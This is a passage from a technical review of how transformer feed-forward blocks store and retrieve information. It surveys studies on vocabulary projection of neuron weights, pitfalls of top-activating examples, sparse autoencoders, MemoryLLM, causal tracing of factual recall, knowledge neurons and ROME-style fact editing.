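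The paper's data on whole blocks fit a simple table of answers less well. On 4,000 prefixes from held-out text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, so each output combined hundreds of write vectors. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in the layer. After the block's output was added to the stream, the stream's previous top token usually stayed first, even though the block's own top token was different. When the stream's top token did change, the new one was rarely the block's top token and more often one that had ranked first in neither the stream nor the block. Of 100 such changes in the last layer, 34 were to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier", and 66 were to a distant one, such as from "people" to "same".

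### Write vectors as sets of related tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) revised the claim about write vectors. They argued that a write vector promotes a set of related tokens, which need not include the next token of any particular text. One write vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words.

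The effect on the probabilities follows from the softmax. If a neuron with activation a adds a·w to the stream h, then, leaving normalisation aside, the probability of token t becomes proportional to

exp(u_t · h) × exp(a u_t · w)

where u_t is the token's output vector. The product u_t · w is the same for every prompt, so one can rank the whole vocabulary by it in advance, and only a depends on the text. A positive score does not guarantee that a token gains probability, though. Its factor has to exceed the average factor over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities.

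This time, the annotators looked for patterns shared by at least four of each write vector's 30 top tokens. They examined 160 write vectors from the same 16-layer model, 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2, and random vectors with the same mean and spread. The figures below are the share of top tokens that belonged to a recognised pattern. The figures for write vectors and block outputs exclude groups of punctuation and very common words.

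| Projected vector | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole blocks | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The comparison with random vectors makes this better evidence than the 2020 annotations, but nearly two-thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think their annotators missed some patterns because the task is hard. Each vector took 8.5 minutes, and the tokens came without context and were often rare words or fragments. The low figures for whole blocks are a bigger problem for the account, because the rest of the model receives each block's summed output.

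The same paper tests whether blocks determine the top prediction by raising the winning token's score or by lowering its rivals' scores. The researchers took the ten largest writes in each layer and recorded what each added to a token's score. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a block moved the model's eventual prediction into first place for good, the largest of the ten contributions averaged 8.5 and the mean was 1.3. When a block knocked a token out of first place, the largest contribution to that token's score averaged 4.0 and the mean was 0.1. They conclude that blocks work mainly by raising scores, and that losing tokens are overtaken rather than pushed down. The evidence is weaker in the 16-layer model, where the mean contribution was about zero for both winners and losers. Even in GPT-2, some of the ten writes substantially lowered the winner's score, with the lowest contribution averaging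 −4.9.

"Promotion" here describes only what the neurons wrote, so it covers both retrieval and amplification.

The researchers tested whether the projections are useful in practice with two applications. In the first, they spent under five minutes looking through projections in GPT-2 for write vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". They fixed the activations of ten neurons with such write vectors at 3 and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, compared with 37.2% for an existing method called self-debiasing and 46.9% for a list of banned words. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Using ten write vectors chosen by an automatic toxicity grader instead reduced the toxic share only to 52.7%.

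The second application used the clusters of the ten largest writes to guess whether the prediction had already settled, and skipped the remaining layers if so. This saved 20% of the computation in the 16-layer model, and the early answer matched the full model's 94.1% of the time. Classifiers trained on the stream itself did about as well.

The toxicity result is causal evidence that some write vectors affect the output as their projections indicate. But the researchers set the activations by hand, which bypasses the read vectors, so the result is not evidence that neurons detect particular input patterns.

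### Problems with top-activating examples

The evidence for read vectors comes from the texts that activate a neuron most, and these can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a unit in the last layer of BERT, an older model that produces representations of sentences. Each of three text collections, taken alone, would have suggested a clear but wrong interpretation of the unit. The sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs in the Quora collection, and descriptions of historical events that began with dates in the Wikipedia collection. In the collection of novels, they were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

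They then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a unit most, 14% of the sets drawn at random, and 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's space, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction will resemble each other. The 2020 study of feed-forward neurons used a single dataset and had no comparison with random directions. It argued that three similar prefixes would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences, which is true, but random sentences are a weaker control than random directions.

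The criticism applies only in part to feed-forward neurons, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of BERT's final representation, not neurons with their own nonlinearity. One has to measure whether a feed-forward neuron's top examples show a clearer pattern than those of a random direction.

Another problem is that a neuron's strongest activations may not be typical. *Fluent dreaming for language models*, a 2024 paper on generating text that activates a chosen neuron, describes a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to "example", "ejemplo" and even the misspelling "exmaple". The paper reports that such phrases are the main trigger only when the activation is above 5. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found something similar in coordinates of Llama's hidden states. One coordinate took middling values on news about microchips and its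 highest values on technology stories with a business angle, such as subscription plans for wireless access, so a list of its top examples would have emphasized the wrong topic.

Polysemantic neurons make this worse, since a list of 25 texts may contain only the strongest of the several patterns a neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's activating texts into clusters and refines a separate explanation for each against the neuron's measured activations. These explanations track activations significantly better than those written in a single pass.

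Vocabulary projection works best for interpreting write vectors in late layers, whereas describing read vectors by their input patterns seems to work best in early ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a 2023 method that turned activating texts into explicit patterns and used them to predict activations. The predictions were good in early layers but got progressively worse in later ones. The models in that study had an unusual activation function, designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

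### Are neurons harder to interpret than learned features?

Because neurons can be polysemantic, many researchers have stopped using them as units of analysis. They instead train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal vector as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests what this gains by evaluating feed-forward neurons on a benchmark designed for autoencoders.

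In one test, a language model summarises the texts on which a unit is active, then uses the summary to predict where the unit will be active in new text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Units | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Neurons, keeping only the ten most active per token | 0.77 | 0.81 |
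| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Neurons are only slightly behind autoencoders, and on some other tests they do as well or better. They were less likely to split a simple concept, such as "starts with S", across several units. Autoencoders were better at separating correlated attributes, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues warn that the score for this is unstable.

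The last row of the table shows that the test is easy to do well on, since neurons with random weights have stored nothing yet score within 0.03 of trained ones in Gemma. In the third row, ten neurons per token are nearly as easy to describe as autoencoder features, but they account for only 16% of the variance in the block's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the autoencoders. Most of the block's output therefore comes from the many neurons that are less active.

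An annotator also rated 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma without knowing which were which. Of the neurons, 6 responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, 8 to broader concepts, and 36 to nothing the annotator could identify. For the autoencoder features, the counts were 6, 9 and 35. The 2020 study found a pattern for every neuron it examined, but it used a different model and a looser standard. It required a pattern in only three of 25 texts, whereas Ye and colleagues asked whether ten texts showed a clear pattern overall. With one annotator and 50 neurons, the exact proportion is uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a feed-forward block is mostly a readable table of input patterns and output tokens.

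Neurons can still be useful units for explaining a model's behaviour, even if not all of them have short descriptions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons, a group small enough to study, are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

### Splitting a neuron into several vocabulary directions

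ROTATE, the method of Avrahamy and colleagues, starts from the possibility that an illegible neuron is a mixture of legible parts. It works on the weights alone and requires no text. The signal it uses is kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For a vector's projected token scores z, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

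A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 998. A vector that promotes one small group of tokens should therefore have high kurtosis, while a vector that mixes many groups should have a kurtosis closer to 3. Among write vectors that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

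Given a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where z now holds the token scores of v, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards peaked token scores. The rest penalises moving away from w, since otherwise the search could end at any peaked direction, whether or not the neuron contains it. The method produces v by reflecting w, and adjusts the reflection by gradient descent. It then masks the tokens with extreme scores, so that the next search has to find something else, and repeats this 50 times. The results are the neuron's "vocabulary channels". Together they reconstruct the original vector with a cosine above 0.95.

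The researchers scored the channels of 100 random neurons per layer for faithfulness and completeness. To test faithfulness, they had a language model describe each channel and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. To test completeness, they took texts that strongly activate the neuron, found the channel that best matched each text, and asked a model to pick that channel's description out of five. They compared the channels with the sparse autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights, using the better of two ways of describing those features.

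| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Random baselines scored 0.17 to 0.25 on faithfulness and 0.20 on completeness. ROTATE clearly outperformed both alternatives, though in Gemma more than half of the channels failed the faithfulness test. The completeness test used only each neuron's 1,000 strongest inputs among two million tokens, so it doesn't cover the weaker activations that make up most of a neuron's activity.

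Removing channels gave clearer results. When the researchers removed one channel from a write vector and had the model put the remaining vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average. On the input side, removing the channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing other channels barely changed it. This input-side result is partly due to the method, because the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with which it had the largest dot product.

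Results from ROTATE also support the complaint about top-activating examples. The researchers combined the channel descriptions for each neuron into one and compared it with a description that a leading automated method derived from the neuron's strongest examples. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge model rated ROTATE's description better in 63% to 69% of comparisons. ROTATE also beat a simpler baseline that combined top examples with vocabulary projection on these moderate activations, but the two nearly tied on the strongest ones.

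If most neurons are mixtures, the original account can't be fixed just by adding entries. A mixed neuron, like the hypothetical one for France and interface code, writes all its channels at once, whichever input pattern activates it. It therefore can't store "A gives C" and "B gives D" as separate pairs, and other neurons have to cancel the output that doesn't fit the input.

### A model whose blocks are literal tables

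Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, took the opposite route and built a transformer in which the memory account is true by design. Attention works as usual, but every feed-forward block reads the embedding of the current token, x₀, instead of the stream:

h″ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(x₀)

Each layer still has its own SwiGLU block and its own normalisation. Since x₀ depends only on the token at that position, a block can produce at most 128,256 different outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. After training, one can compute them all, store them in a table and discard the block. For the largest model, with 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions, the tables for all the blocks would hold about 6.3 billion numbers, nearly eight times the number of parameters in the blocks. The blocks are thus a compressed form of the tables, and similar tokens share neurons. When the researchers grouped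 tokens by their activations in the first layer, they got clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places.

They trained these models and ordinary ones on the same 50 billion tokens. "Active" parameters exclude the blocks that a table can replace.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737 million | 737 million | 19.7 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.9 |
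| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.1 |
| Ordinary | 265 million | 265 million | 23.2 |

In a model with 737 million total parameters, reading only the token raises perplexity by 2.4 points. The table is still useful, because the same model does better than an ordinary one with slightly more active parameters. It closes about a third of the gap between the small and the large ordinary model.

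An ordinary block therefore gets much of its value from reading context, and a dictionary of single tokens is a poor model of it. For example, "Jordan" calls for different associations after "Michael" than after "the river", and only a block that reads the residual stream can distinguish the two cases. This is consistent with the key-value account, whose keys were always patterns in the preceding text. Lost memory may not be the only cause of the gap, because blocks in MemoryLLM also can't process one another's outputs, which leaves the model with fewer successive steps of computation.

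Flex-MemoryLLM, a hybrid, narrows the gap by giving three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters to a component that reads the residual stream and the rest to the token table. At about 1.2 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens, it nearly matched an ordinary model of the same total size. A large part of the feed-forward parameters can evidently be useful without context, although this does not establish that they operate without context in a model that doesn't force them to.

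Jaiswal and colleagues also scaled down the blocks' outputs in a trained MemoryLLM and concluded that this hurts recall more than reasoning. Halving the outputs reduced accuracy by 70% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. On the tasks they classed as reasoning, accuracy fell by 11% on HellaSwag, 4% on Winogrande and 1% on BoolQ. The difference between recall and reasoning may be real, but these tasks exaggerate it, because the model had little accuracy to lose on Winogrande and BoolQ. It initially scored 52% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 62% on BoolQ, where always answering yes gives the same score. HellaSwag has four options, and counting only accuracy above chance, the model lost about 35% there, compared with 75% on ARC-Easy.

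The same team later returned to ordinary blocks and added a token memory beside them in *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026). They argue that ordinary blocks have to both transform the stream and store token-specific knowledge, and that the stream is a poor index for that knowledge. In a one-billion-parameter model, they swapped pairs such as "their" and "there" in otherwise identical sentences and found that the two streams stayed very close together until the last few layers. If the block's inputs for two tokens are a distance δ apart, and its output can change at most L times as fast as its input, then its two outputs differ by at most Lδ. If the correct additions for the two tokens are a distance C apart, the block's error on at least one of them must be at least (C − Lδ)/2. With δ = 0.1, L = 5 and C = 2, that error is at least 0.75.

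The bound holds for any block, but it is less clear how much it matters in practice, because the researchers measured distances in the stream itself, while the block reads a normalised copy. Normalising enlarges small differences when the stream vector is short. The experiment is more persuasive. After 200 billion training tokens, the model with the added memory had a lower loss than the ordinary model in all ten groups of tokens, from the rarest to the most common.

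## Recall of facts

A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" has to get the answer from its weights. The claim that it gets the answer from the feed-forward blocks rests on four premises:

1. The weights contain an association between the subject and the answer.
2. Feed-forward blocks add the attribute to the subject's representation, so the model can't answer without them.
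3. Particular parts of the blocks, such as individual neurons, hold particular facts.
4. Changing the weights of those parts changes the fact and little else, which confirms that the fact was there.

Hardly anyone disputes that the model's weights store factual associations. There is good evidence that MLP blocks add attributes, at least for simple facts about named people and things. The assumptions about particular parts of the model and about editing have held up less well.

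### From "Michael Jordan" to "basketball"

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced this kind of prompt by studying how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf, which indicated that the answer should be a sport but did not favour any of the three.

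An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own weights. Counting layers from 0, the prompt about Michael Jordan takes this path:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the position of "Jordan". The stream there is now roughly the sum of one vector for "Michael" as a first name and another for "Jordan" as a surname.
2. The feed-forward blocks in layers 2 to 6 process this sum. After layer 6, a linear classifier can read "plays basketball" from the stream at "Jordan".
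3. Later attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, attend from the final word "of" back to "Jordan" and copy the sport to the final position.
4. The output matrix converts the copied vector into a high score for "basketball".

The team tested this account by removing the parts of the model that it leaves out. They first replaced the later layers with a linear classifier built from the weights of head 20 and the output vectors of the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then gave the model the athletes' names without the rest of the prompt and removed the output of all attention blocks from layer 2 onwards. The classifier still identified the right sport for 85% of athletes after layer 6, and for up to 94% after more layers. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

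In this stripped-down model, the feed-forward blocks have to do most of the work, because the sum of two name vectors is a poor guide to someone's sport. Any linear function f of such a sum satisfies

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If a linear function gives both real basketball players a score of 1 for basketball, its scores for the two invented names must add up to 2, so at least one invented name also scores 1 or more. Responding to "Michael" and "Jordan" only when they occur together requires a nonlinear step. A linear classifier trained on the summed name vectors was right for about half of the athletes it had not seen in training, probably because some names are distinctive enough on their own. The blocks in layers 2 to 6 account for much of the remaining accuracy.

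Pythia uses several blocks to do what a single block does in Beckmann's idealised version of this example, and the roles of its individual neurons are much harder to identify.

### Evidence that the blocks are needed

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where recall happens with a method they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 facts. The first run was normal, for instance on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the second run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its value from the first run. The benefit of restoring it is

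indirect effect = P(answer | noise, activation restored) − P(answer | noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

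This shows that feed-forward output at the subject matters, but it doesn't show what that output contains. The noise hides the subject's identity, so a restored activation could help because it represents "Space Needle", even if later layers supply "Seattle". In another test, they restored the clean stream at the subject's last token but held the feed-forward outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. So the feed-forward blocks in between must compute something from the subject that the answer depends on.

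Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what information the residual stream holds at the subject's last token. They used about 1,200 questions that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They projected the stream at that token onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark".

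Very little of this information was present at the start. When they averaged the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the attributes rate was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. They then set the output of ten consecutive feed-forward blocks to zero at the subject's last token. Removing early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 reduced the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88%, whereas removing attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. Removing ten blocks in a row could disrupt much else, but general damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since removing attention blocks had a much smaller one.

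However, the attributes rate measures relatedness, and related words are not always true attributes. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The early blocks seem to add a broad set of associations, and something else has to select the answer from them.

Geva and colleagues found that attention usually makes this selection. In 68.2% of the questions, the output of at least one attention block at the final position had the model's answer as its top token. The same was true of feed-forward blocks in 31.3% of the questions, but in some of those cases attention had already written the answer in an earlier layer, so the feed-forward block may only have amplified it. Attention also did more than copy the most prominent attribute, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation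 before attention raised it to first place.

That selection depends on information from the relation, "plays the sport of". When the researchers blocked the final position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in the prompt reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives the relation first, then uses it to find the matching attribute of the subject.

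Attention heads also store some associations. When attention produced the answer, the weights of at least one head ranked it among the ten highest-scoring tokens for one of the subject's tokens in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. This limits what one can conclude from the 88% drop. Feed-forward blocks supply most of the general information about a subject, but attention heads may store part of the specific link to the answer. Researchers have not settled whether the blocks add missing attributes or amplify faint traces of them, and some propose that strengthening neurons are responsible for much of the blocks' contribution.

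### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the most specific claim about storage. They looked for individual neurons that express facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text, using 27,738 facts across 34 relations, with about nine phrasings per relation.

They scored each neuron at the position of the blank by increasing its activation gradually from zero to its normal value ā and adding up the effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

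score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα = P(ā) − P(0)

P′ is the slope of P with respect to the neuron's activation. The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so a neuron's score is how much the probability P would fall if that neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps, selected high-scoring neurons for each phrasing of a fact, and kept those shared by most phrasings.

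This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average was between two and five, so this result doesn't show that BERT needs about four neurons to store a fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations increased it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed the probability by less than 2%. This difference is hardly surprising, since the researchers had selected the knowledge neurons for their effect on this probability. A more independent test used new text from the web. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and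 the answer, with the answer masked, compared with 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the subject.

However, a neuron that only amplifies "Dublin" could pass all of these tests. Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, at the position where the model predicts the answer, so earlier layers may already have added "Dublin" to the residual stream. Removing the "Dublin" direction from the stream and checking whether the neurons still activate would settle whether they only amplify it.

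Some of the neurons also seem to represent a relation more than a fact. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that occurred most often among facts about birthplaces and set their write vectors to zero. Perplexity rose by 107% on birthplaces but by only 1% on other relations. Twenty neurons are far too few to store everyone's birthplace, but they could plausibly signal that the missing word is a birthplace.

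The researchers also tried to edit facts by changing write vectors. For each knowledge neuron, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. The method did worse when Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave a chosen false answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before.

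*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), by Niu and colleagues, questions whether neurons that capture patterns also store knowledge. They found that the methods used to edit facts can also change how a model handles certain grammatical phenomena, and they concluded that the patterns in feed-forward weights do not amount to knowledge. How much this matters depends on what we mean by knowledge. But if a method for finding facts works just as well on grammar, its success doesn't show that the model has a special store of facts.

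### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues instead associated each fact with a pattern of activation across the whole hidden layer. They treated the block's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps these patterns (keys) to the block's outputs (values). To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which inserts a new key and value into a single block.

Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Let k be the pattern of activation at the last token of "Space Needle", and let v be an output that would lead the model to answer "Paris". The new matrix Ŵ should satisfy Ŵk = v and otherwise change the block's outputs as little as possible. The least-squares solution is

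Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as required. For any other pattern k′, the output changes by

(kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k) × (v − Wk)

The side effects therefore depend on how similar k′ is to k. If C were the identity matrix and k and k′ were unit vectors with a dot product of 0.1, the other subject would receive a tenth of the change. C⁻¹ gives less weight to combinations of neurons that are active in most text, so the edit depends mainly on what is distinctive about the subject.

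The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one. The edit shifts each neuron's write vector along the same direction, Λ, by an amount that varies by neuron, and this account does not include a single neuron dedicated to the Space Needle.

To find k, the researchers averaged the activations over 50 short random texts followed by the subject. They found v by gradient descent, searching for a block output that made the model produce the new answer. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still describe the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

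They tested the method on CounterFact, a new set of 21,919 false statements. The table gives results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model prefers the false answer to the true one. The last column shows how often it still prefers the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
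|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Its edits also affected the text the model then wrote. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics. Editing worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects.

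The edits work in only one direction. Changing the city a model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's landmark. This is expected of a memory that retrieves attributes from subjects, but facts learned in training may not have the same form as the edits.

Two features of the method make successful editing weaker evidence that the edited block stored the fact. First, the search for v uses the rest of the network to find an output that produces the desired answer, so success shows that the later layers can use such an output, whether or not the block originally supplied the fact. Second, matrices outside feed-forward blocks can also be treated as memories. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

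### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers that store that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact separately, then edited it with ROME in each of nine layers. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

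Causal tracing did not predict how well edits worked. In layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range editing methods normally target, yet editing in that range still worked.

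The study's most quoted figures are that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and that adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures need some care because average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably came from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for the tracing results to explain.

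The conclusion does not depend on those figures. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures, including success on paraphrases. They also tried four editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. In these tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in an artificial task where the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject, as in causal tracing.

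They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. An edit in one layer can then override what other layers contribute. ROME replaces the output of a single block, Wk, with v and leaves the other blocks' weights unchanged, so those blocks may still write the old attribute. ROME searches for v in the full model, so it finds an output strong enough to override theirs. The old association can therefore remain in other blocks even though the model no longer expresses it.

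Every edit in the study was to a feed-forward block, so the results are not evidence against the view that feed-forward blocks store facts. They do undermine the use of editing to confirm that a particular layer stores a fact, because an edit that changes an answer shows only that the layer can influence the answer, and many layers can do that.

Later work on editing fits this interpretation. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing a model's moral judgements, applies ROME in a preset layer without causal tracing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the rank-one form of an edit can be used to identify the edited layer, and the changed weights to identify the relation. If training stored each fact as one large rank-one change to a single matrix, an additional change of this kind should be hard to detect, so facts learned over many training steps are probably spread more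 widely.

### A stored answer or a reusable relation

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that recalling some facts involves adding a vector that represents the relation, rather than using a feed-forward block to map the subject to the answer. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming capital cities, capitalising words and forming the past tense. Adding the vector was a key step in many of these tasks, and a feed-forward block usually did it.

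When the prompt asks for the capital of Poland, "Poland" first becomes the top token when the residual stream is projected onto the vocabulary. A feed-forward block then adds its output to the stream, and "Warsaw" becomes the top token. This output seems to turn a country into its capital rather than encode "Warsaw" specifically. In one experiment, researchers took the output from one such prompt and added it to the stream while the model processed the meaningless sequence "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The sequence doesn't mention capitals, and the model would normally predict "China" next. With the added vector, "Beijing" became the top token.

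Pavlick (2024) gives the overall results in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, a talk about this and related work. The correct capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. The equivalent vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the one for the past tense in 7.8%. So the vectors usually raise the rank of the correct token, but often not to first place.

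Such a vector can't pick out the right city by itself. If we ignore normalisation and later layers, it raises the score of "Warsaw" just as much in the prompt about China as in the prompt about Poland. "Beijing" can get the highest score only if the residual stream already gives it a higher score than other capitals, presumably because the representations of China and Beijing have something in common. On this account, the block supplies "capital city", and the link between China and Beijing comes from that similarity.

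The experiment doesn't rule out a second explanation, because the later layers kept running after the researchers added the vector. One of those layers could contain a neuron that detects "China" together with "capital city" and writes "Beijing". The added vector would then trigger retrieval in that later layer, rather than supply the answer itself. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compute the scores immediately after adding the vector, without the later feed-forward blocks.

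Pavlick also reports that the mechanism doesn't appear for relations in which several subjects share an answer, such as a person's nationality. GPT-2 Medium got 73% of nationality questions right, so it must have used some other method. Vector addition is badly suited to such relations because, if Balzac and Hugo have different representations, adding the same vector to both can't move both exactly to "French". Athletes' sports are also this kind of relation, since hundreds of players share "basketball". The work on capitals and the work on athletes may therefore describe different mechanisms, each correct for its own kind of fact.

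The feed-forward blocks were necessary for naming capitals only when the model had to recall the answer. If the prompt included "The capital of China is Beijing", the model could copy the city, and removing the feed-forward updates made no difference. This supports the premise that the blocks contribute information from training, even when that information is a general relation rather than a particular city.

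### The search for lookup neurons

Researchers at Google DeepMind had narrowed the lookup of facts about athletes down to five feed-forward blocks, which made these facts a good test of whether one can find the entries of a stored table. They compared two hypotheses about how those blocks work.

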